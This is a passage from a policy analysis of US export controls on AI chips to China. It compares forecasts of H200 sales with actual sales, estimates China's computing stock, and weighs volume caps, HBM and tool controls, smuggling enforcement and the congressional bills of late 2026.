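| All of Huawei's chips, Epoch AI | 880,000 | 1.1 |
| All Chinese designers' chips | 600,000–1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 |

The last two rows are the right comparison for how much a million H200s would have added to China's supply in 2026, because a chip with stockpiled memory works as well as any other. The first three rows compare the imports with what China could produce without foreign HBM or slower substitutes. The stockpiled memory can be used only once, so IFP's figure is more useful for judging how long China would take to replace the imports with its own high-end chips.

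### What happened instead

In late February 2026, David Peters, a US Commerce Department official, told a House committee that as far as he knew, no H200s had been sold to Chinese companies, according to The Sun Daily's *No Nvidia H200 AI chips sold in China despite eased US rules* (2026). Large sales did not begin until the quarter ending 25 October, and Nvidia had stopped shipping by mid-November.

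| Forecast or scenario | H200s in 2026 | Actual sales as a share |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire's scenario | 3 million | 3% |
| Institute for Progress, maximum under the rule | up to 1 million | 9% |
| IAPS, maximum under the rule | about 890,000 | 10% |
| Forecast of a 60% share | 440,000–660,000 | 13–20% |

The last column uses the estimate of 89,000 chips for the October quarter. Sales in other quarters would raise the percentages, but probably not by much.

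McGuire and IFP calculated what exports could do, not how many chips Nvidia would sell, so low sales do not prove their arithmetic wrong. If Huawei made 880,000 H100e, the actual sales would lower the American advantage at FP8 on IFP's scale only from 21 to about 19. The 60% forecast was a prediction, and it was too high. H200s provided only about 9% to 15% of the combined computing power of H200 sales and Huawei's likely 2026 output, and counting smuggled chips would lower that share further. The forecast also put the Ascends' contribution at only about 180,000 to 270,000 H100e, far less than Huawei's likely output.

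The forecasts were wrong mainly because they did not anticipate how tightly China would restrict imports. IFP noted in December 2025 that China had banned the H20 but had not restricted the H200, and it expected Chinese companies to buy large numbers of H200s. Nvidia had enough chips to supply them. By March 2026 it had made about 250,000 H200s for China, in addition to its earlier stock of 700,000.

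Wang and Delach report that China's government had authorised 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance early in the year, but that the companies had not ordered them. By July, the government was reportedly considering authorising less than half that number for all buyers. Most of the chips that the United States licensed had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

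If China had admitted all 600,000 of the H200s reportedly in Hong Kong, they would have provided between 43% and 58% of the combined total, much closer to the 60% forecast. The forecast was therefore wrong mainly about Chinese import policy, which could still change.

China's total has grown mostly through domestic production. By the end of 2026, China had about 2.5 to 3.1 million H100e inside its borders, based on ChinaTalk's 1.82 million plus the year's likely domestic output and the H200 sales. The total could be up to 3.6 million if smuggling continued at its 2025 rate. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold over the year, to about 50 million, China's share fell from 9% to between 5% and 7%. Including the chips in Hong Kong would raise that share by about one percentage point.

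## What the figures imply for export policy

People who disagree about American chip exports often disagree about facts that can be checked against the estimates. Advocates of restriction assume that Chinese factories cannot replace the American chips that China would lose, while advocates of licensed sales assume that those chips would take customers from Huawei. China's government assumes that domestic suppliers will eventually fill the gap and that the United States could stop sales at any time.

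### The case for restriction

McGuire wants the United States to keep as large a lead in computing power as it can. He argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, researchers, algorithms, applications and electricity, which leaves hardware as the one clear American advantage. In CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, he calls chip controls "the only U.S. policy capable of slowing China's AI progress".

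McGuire's argument depends on Chinese production being small, which it is. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. McGuire wrote that three million H200s would at least triple the computing power China could add that year. Chinese designers probably made the equivalent of 0.6 to 1.2 million H100s in 2026, so three million H200s would have multiplied the year's new supply by 3.5 to 6.

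His second worry is that Chinese cloud companies with enough chips would build data centres around the world and compete with American providers. The 2026 volumes give little reason to expect this, because Chinese companies were short of chips at home and the January 2026 rule offers its lenient review only for chips that go to China or Macau. The worry would be more serious if China could import millions of chips and had some to spare.

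Michael Horowitz, another contributor to the CFR article, is concerned about military use. National totals cannot confirm or rule out this concern, because a military project might need only a small share of the chips China already has.

### The case for licensed sales

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI systems on American technology. He added that American buyers should get the newest chips first and be able to get more of them than any other country (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

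The Trump administration argues that selling H200s to China would draw customers away from Chinese chipmakers, which would then lose revenue and the feedback they need to improve (Phillips-Robins, 2025, *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*). ITIF (2025), a Washington technology policy think tank, adds that the H200 belongs to a generation Nvidia introduced in 2022, so China would get good American chips but not the best ones.

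The problem with the administration's argument is that chip sales large enough to hurt Huawei would first give China a great deal of computing power. During a shortage, an imported chip displaces almost no domestic ones, because Huawei can sell to the next customer waiting. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s. If even half of those orders were genuine, Nvidia could have sold a million chips without taking any sales from Huawei, and China would have had over 50% more computing power inside its borders than in early 2026.

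China's government limits imports of AI chips and reserves part of the market for domestic ones. Foreign sales can therefore take customers from Chinese chipmakers only to the extent that Beijing allows.

The claim that chip sales keep Chinese laboratories dependent on Nvidia's software is more convincing. Those laboratories still train mostly on Nvidia chips, and Huawei's training software is weaker as a result. But many of them were already using smuggled or rented Nvidia chips, so licensed sales preserve a dependence that existed before those sales.

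### Beijing's case for self-reliance

In July 2026, after American lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, China's government denounced the curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Its response is to buy foreign chips only where it must. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, who studies China at the Council on Foreign Relations, says Beijing is buying chips now to learn and intends to build its own later.

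The repeated changes in H20 policy and the November 2026 limits on renting support the belief that American supply is unreliable.

Whether domestic suppliers can take over is much less certain. They could meet the minimum workload in 2028 only if demand grows slowly or software keeps improving. Self-reliance also slows model development now. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would provide computing power equal to between half and all of what Chinese designers probably produced in 2026. A government that expects another cutoff might reasonably accept the slower development.

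### Why quantity can matter more than the best chip

A per-chip threshold limits the performance of each chip but not the number that China can buy. Nvidia's H20 was slow at arithmetic, but Chinese companies bought so many that the chips added a great deal of inference capacity.

Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 desktop cards, which need no licence, could add about as much computing power in China as the largest number of H200s that the January rule would permit. Nvidia may make 3 million of these cards in 2027. If China got all of them, they could add the equivalent of up to 0.9 million H100s.

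Much AI work can be spread over many weaker chips. Serving users can easily be divided among them, and so can research, because a laboratory runs many separate experiments. Phillips-Robins notes that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research rather than for training or running its public models. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* likewise describes export controls as a way to widen the gap in total computing power and treats semiconductors themselves as secondary.

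A threshold on chip performance can also be too strict on small sales. A thousand B300s would add only 2,300 H100e but face a presumption of denial, while hundreds of thousands of weaker chips may be approved.

Thresholds are still useful because relying on many slow chips hurts large training runs more than other workloads. Keeping the best chips out of China makes training there more expensive, even if China can buy all the weaker chips it wants.

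A threshold tied to American progress allows China to buy more powerful chips each year. The administration has reportedly planned to sell chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art" (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026, *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*). Nvidia's B200 came out in late 2024, so it would be old enough to qualify by the end of 2026. If the January rule's volume cap then applied to it, and Nvidia had shipped 2 million B200s to American users, China could buy half as many, or 1 million. Those would provide about 2.3 million H100e, more than the combined computing power of all the AI chips inside China in early 2026.

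### Matching China's best chip and capping the total

Phillips-Robins and Tan propose that the United States allow sales to China only of chips that are no better than the best one Chinese companies can buy at home in commercial quantities. It would also cap the number sold so that American computing power stays about eight or nine times China's. American companies could then compete with Huawei, but China would not automatically benefit from each new generation of Nvidia chips.

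Huawei's products make the quality limit unstable. The 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, so a limit based on it would exclude the H200, which has a TPP of 15,800. The 910C has since sold out, and its successor, the 950DT, has a TPP of only about 8,750, which would lower the limit by 30%. Huawei first scheduled its next generation for late 2027 but now plans to release the 960DT early that year. With a planned TPP of about 16,000, that chip would raise the limit just enough to admit the H200. Officials would have to judge when the 960DT had become widely available, and its availability depends on how much memory Huawei can obtain.

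The cap on the total is even harder, because it requires an agreed count of China's chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, would allow sales only when the American lead is at least 10 to 1, and Phillips-Robins and Tan put the present lead at between 9 and 12 to 1. About 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, according to the Institute for Progress. That share of a world stock of 20 million H100e is 15 million, which the table divides by four versions of ChinaTalk's early 2026 count of China's stock.

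| What counts as China's | H100e | American lead | Sales under Moolenaar's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 12.9 to 1 | allowed |
| Plus other Chinese designers' chips | 1.37 million | 10.9 to 1 | allowed |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 8.2 to 1 | blocked |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.85 million | 5.3 to 1 | blocked |

Whether Nvidia may sell any chips therefore depends on whether officials count smuggled ones. Moolenaar suggests that American intelligence agencies produce the estimate once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan reply that these agencies are poorly suited to such commercial questions, and that a mistaken estimate would determine a year's orders and its effects would last as long as the chips do.

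A fixed ratio also permits more sales as American companies buy more chips. If the world's stock grew to 50 million H100e by the end of 2026 and the American share stayed at 75%, the United States would have 37.5 million, or 12 to 15 times the estimated 2.5 to 3.1 million that China had inside its borders. Moolenaar's rule would then allow another 0.65 to 1.25 million H200s. It could therefore permit about as many chips as the administration's January rule, although it sounds stricter.

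The Institute for Progress calculates the January limit from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s worldwide by the end of 2025. It assumes that about half were H200s and that American users received 75% of those:

2.1 million × 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 787,500 H200s

Adding about 30,000 AMD chips brings the total to 817,000, and the upper figure of a million allows for sales that Epoch AI missed. Phillips-Robins and Tan write that the rule could permit as many as 2 million, which is close to half of all the H100s and H200s in Epoch AI's estimate. The lower figures are more plausible because the rule counts each model separately and counts only American users.

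Selling China 2 million more H200s would have reduced the American lead in installed computing power at the end of 2026 to about 7 or 8 to 1. That is a large change, but it would have left the United States far ahead. Phillips-Robins writes that unrestricted sales of more than 2 million chips would shrink this lead from more than 10 times to between 1.2 and 5 times, but the IFP scenarios behind those figures describe chips produced in a single year, not all installed chips.

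### How H200 production can cost American buyers

The lead also depends on what American companies can buy. The Institute for Progress argues that when suppliers cannot expand, making H200s for China takes more computing power from American customers than China gains. The H200 and the B200 use the same kind of memory stack, six in an H200 and eight in a B200:

100,000 H200s × 6 stacks = 600,000 stacks

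600,000 stacks ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s

At 8 bits, a B200 runs at 4,500 TFLOPS and an H200 at 1,979, so the lost B200s would have provided 1.7 times as much computing power as the exported H200s:

(75,000 × 4,500) ÷ (100,000 × 1,979) ≈ 1.7

This result needs three conditions, and the Institute for Progress gives evidence for each.

1. Chips for Chinese and American customers must need at least one of the same inputs. The H200 and B200 share their memory stacks, and TSMC uses 85–90% of the same tools for its various advanced processes.
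2. That input must be scarce. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had sold all their HBM for 2026, and TSMC's chief executive said that demand for its 3 nm wafers was three times what it could supply.
3. American customers must be the ones who would otherwise get the input. In March 2026, Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity from H200s to its new Vera Rubin chips to meet American demand.

The evidence for scarcity is strong, but the figure of 1.7 is a maximum. It assumes that memory is the scarcest input and that nobody can make more of it. An H200 uses one large logic die and a B200 uses two, so if logic dies were the limit instead, making 100,000 H200s would displace about 50,000 B200s. At similar die sizes and yields, the computing power lost would be only 1.14 times the amount exported. Packaging may also have been less of a conflict than it seems, because another company, Amkor, reportedly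 packages most of the H200s for China.

Nvidia's newest chips use different kinds of memory from the H200. To supply Rubins instead of H200s, memory makers would have to change what they produce, which takes longer than moving finished stacks from one Nvidia product to another. The exact trade-off between the H200's six memory stacks and the B200's eight therefore matters less as Nvidia moves on from the B200.

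The argument is much weaker for H200s already in stock, because their memory can no longer go into a B200. Selling one to China reduces the computing power available to American companies only if one of them would have bought it, and the loss is then one H200's worth rather than 1.7 times that.

It is unclear how many Americans wanted those chips. The Institute for Progress reports that recorded sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Meanwhile, the price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00, so users still valued the chip. Chinese buyers were offered it at $27,000, below online prices of $30,000 to $34,000, though some large customers could reportedly buy it for $17,000 to $19,000. The Institute for Progress therefore says there is only weak public evidence that selling existing stock causes harm,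 and wants the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ask applicants for their private orders and prices.

Making H200s for China probably reduced American supply only slightly in early 2026. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s for China by March. These displaced at most 187,500 B200s, or about 430,000 H100 equivalents, which is less than 2% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in the year. The displacement happened when Nvidia made the chips, so leaving them in Hong Kong does not restore any supply to American buyers. To protect American supply, BIS would have to look at production plans as well as exports.

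### What each instrument acts on

American officials can restrict China's computing power at several points between the factory and the user. The table compares the amounts of computing power involved. The figures overlap and measure different things, so they cannot be added up.

| Instrument | What it restricts | Computing power involved | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance limits | Quality of legal imports | No limit on the total | At once |
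| Volume caps | Number of legal imports | About 0.8–1 million H200s under the January rule | At once |
| HBM controls | Memory for Chinese chips | Perhaps 0.8–1.4 million H100e a year | When stockpiles run out |
| Controls on chipmaking tools | Chinese logic and memory factories | Part of an output of 1.5–2.2 million H100e in 2028 | Over several years |
| Remote-access rules | Chips that Chinese companies rent | About 0.5–1 million H100e | Within months |
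| Enforcement | Smuggled chips | About 480,000 H100e in 2025 | Depends on detection |

The HBM figure comes from asking what Huawei could make if it could buy all the memory it wanted. Suppose that China starts 20,000 advanced wafers a month, that Huawei gets all of them for 910Cs, and that 30% to 40% of the dies and 75% of the packages work. Each wafer then gives 24 to 32 good dies, and each chip needs two:

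240,000 wafers × 24 to 32 dies ÷ 2 × 0.75 ≈ 2.2 to 2.9 million chips

Without the HBM controls, Huawei could make enough AI chips to provide 1.7 to 2.3 million H100e, at 0.79 H100e each, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 for 2026. This is a ceiling, since Huawei would have no wafers left for phones and its rivals would have none at all. Even so, lifting the HBM controls could help China about as much as selling it a million H200s every year. These controls get far less public attention than sales of finished chips, and McGuire undervalues them in describing chip controls as the only effective policy.

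ITIF considers allied restrictions on chipmaking tools a far more effective way to slow China than broad bans on chips. Tools do matter, because SMIC's lack of EUV machines raises its costs and probably lowers its yields. But blocking the sale of a machine to SMIC today reduces its output for years, while a shipment of H200s adds computing power within months. Tool controls and chip controls therefore work over different periods, and neither replaces the other.

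Controls on chipmaking tools also need Dutch and Japanese cooperation. Phillips-Robins warns that allies may ask why they should give up sales to China while Nvidia sells H200s there. He recommends barring all Chinese companies from buying immersion lithography machines, the DUV tools that SMIC relies on. The Netherlands currently blocks these sales to only some Chinese companies.

Unlike outright bans, licences for finished chips let officials control the pace and quantity of sales and demand something in return. The administration promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates vast numbers of chips in May 2025 and approved just 35,000 six months later. But this leverage ends at delivery, because nobody can recall an H200 from a Chinese data centre. A government can still cut off access to rented chips, which is a reason to prefer renting to selling if the United States wants Chinese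 developers to use American technology at all.

Conditions on who uses an exported chip are hard to enforce. Phillips-Robins expects the United States to struggle to stop chips changing hands inside China, and McGuire has called the January rule unenforceable. A limit on the total number of chips exported does not require tracking each one after it arrives.

Enforcement against smuggling has cost little compared with the value of the smuggled goods. According to City Journal, a magazine that favours strict controls, the hardware in a single broken-up smuggling operation is typically worth more than BIS's annual enforcement budget. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate he believes smugglers are bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China. Stopping a fifth of smuggling at its 2025 rate would keep out about 96,000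 H100e a year, slightly more than Nvidia's H200 sales in the October quarter.

### Bills in Congress

Congress is considering measures that address several of these points. In July 2026, Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Nvidia and AMD then lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). A year earlier, Nvidia had helped keep a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of that year's bill.

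This time the lobbying failed. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding three measures to the final text. His was the last agreement the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). House Republicans published the bill on 8 December, and the House could vote on it within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The Senate and the president must also approve it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

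- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill also requires the Commerce Department to demand licences for remote access.
- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment and would give them 150 days to align their rules with American ones.

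The ban on Blackwells would change little at first, because BIS does not license them for China now. It would mainly stop the administration from approving them before mid-2028. H200s would remain eligible, but Congress could object to each licence. The bill still limits finished chips mainly by quality, and it would not affect weaker cards such as the RTX PRO 5500 unless the Commerce Department changed its thresholds.

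Chip tracking could have a larger effect. Faisal reports that Nvidia has said it will require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence, its chip-tracking software. Tracking would help investigators find a server that had been moved from Malaysia to Shenzhen. It would not identify a Chinese customer renting a server abroad over the internet, so the remote-access provision would still matter.

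The MATCH Act could reduce China's output the most in the long run, but negotiators weakened it. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the weakened version would require them to get American permission. McGuire told Reuters that the measure would still end exports of several important tools that China can buy today.

The 150 days are a weakness because they would give buyers time to stockpile chipmaking machines. Samsung's rush of HBM to China in December 2024 shows how much buyers can stockpile before a control takes full effect, although machines take longer to build than memory, so buyers could not stockpile them as quickly.

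### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Opponents of export controls say the controls create the competitor they are meant to prevent. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that a shortage of American chips will push China to develop its own capacity more effectively. The Internet Governance Project (2026) similarly argues that newer American restrictions reinforce China's commitment to a domestic chip industry.

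Critics of export controls cite Huawei as their main example. The United States cut Huawei off from American technology in 2019, and in 2023 the company released a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* concludes that controls will not stop China from innovating in the longer term. Brookings says that Huawei recovered and produced phones fully competitive with American ones.

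Export controls have strengthened the incentive to make chips in China. When customers cannot buy Nvidia's best products, Huawei can sell everything it makes and raise its prices. The HBM controls have likewise strengthened CXMT's incentive to make HBM, because Chinese buyers now pay several times the normal price for foreign memory.

A stronger incentive does not always lead to more chips. Much of Huawei's growth in 2024 and 2025 came from dies made by TSMC and memory made by Samsung, so it is poor evidence that Chinese factories had caught up. Three years after the 7 nm phone, SMIC's best process is only about as dense as TSMC's N6, and CXMT still discards most of the HBM3E it makes. Shortages of memory and wafers limit Huawei's output, and even with higher revenue, Chinese firms cannot quickly get equipment that foreign governments refuse to sell.

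Phillips-Robins points out that China was pursuing self-sufficiency before the United States restricted AI chips, and Oxford Economics expects it to keep doing so whether or not H200s are available. The controls can therefore account for only part of the effort, and nobody can observe how fast Chinese chipmaking would have developed without them.

The HBM controls allow a rough test of whether the extra effort has outweighed the lost supply. Adding 750,000 slower-memory chips a year for 2027 and 2028 to Epoch AI's estimates implies that Huawei will make about 3.4 million H100e from 2026 to 2028. With unlimited foreign memory and no increase in China's supply of advanced wafers, it could have made 5.1 to 6.9 million. This second estimate may be too high because Huawei would probably not have received every advanced wafer, or too low because wafer production is growing. Even if the controls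 caused all of CXMT's progress in HBM, they would probably still leave China with less computing power at the end of 2028 than it would have had without them.

After that, the objection becomes stronger, because a working HBM industry would keep producing and Huawei would no longer need foreign memory. For bans on finished chips, the danger is mainly that a laboratory that cannot get Nvidia chips has to help Huawei improve its software tools. For chipmaking equipment, the objection is weaker for now, because China must learn to build the machines before it can use them to make more chips.
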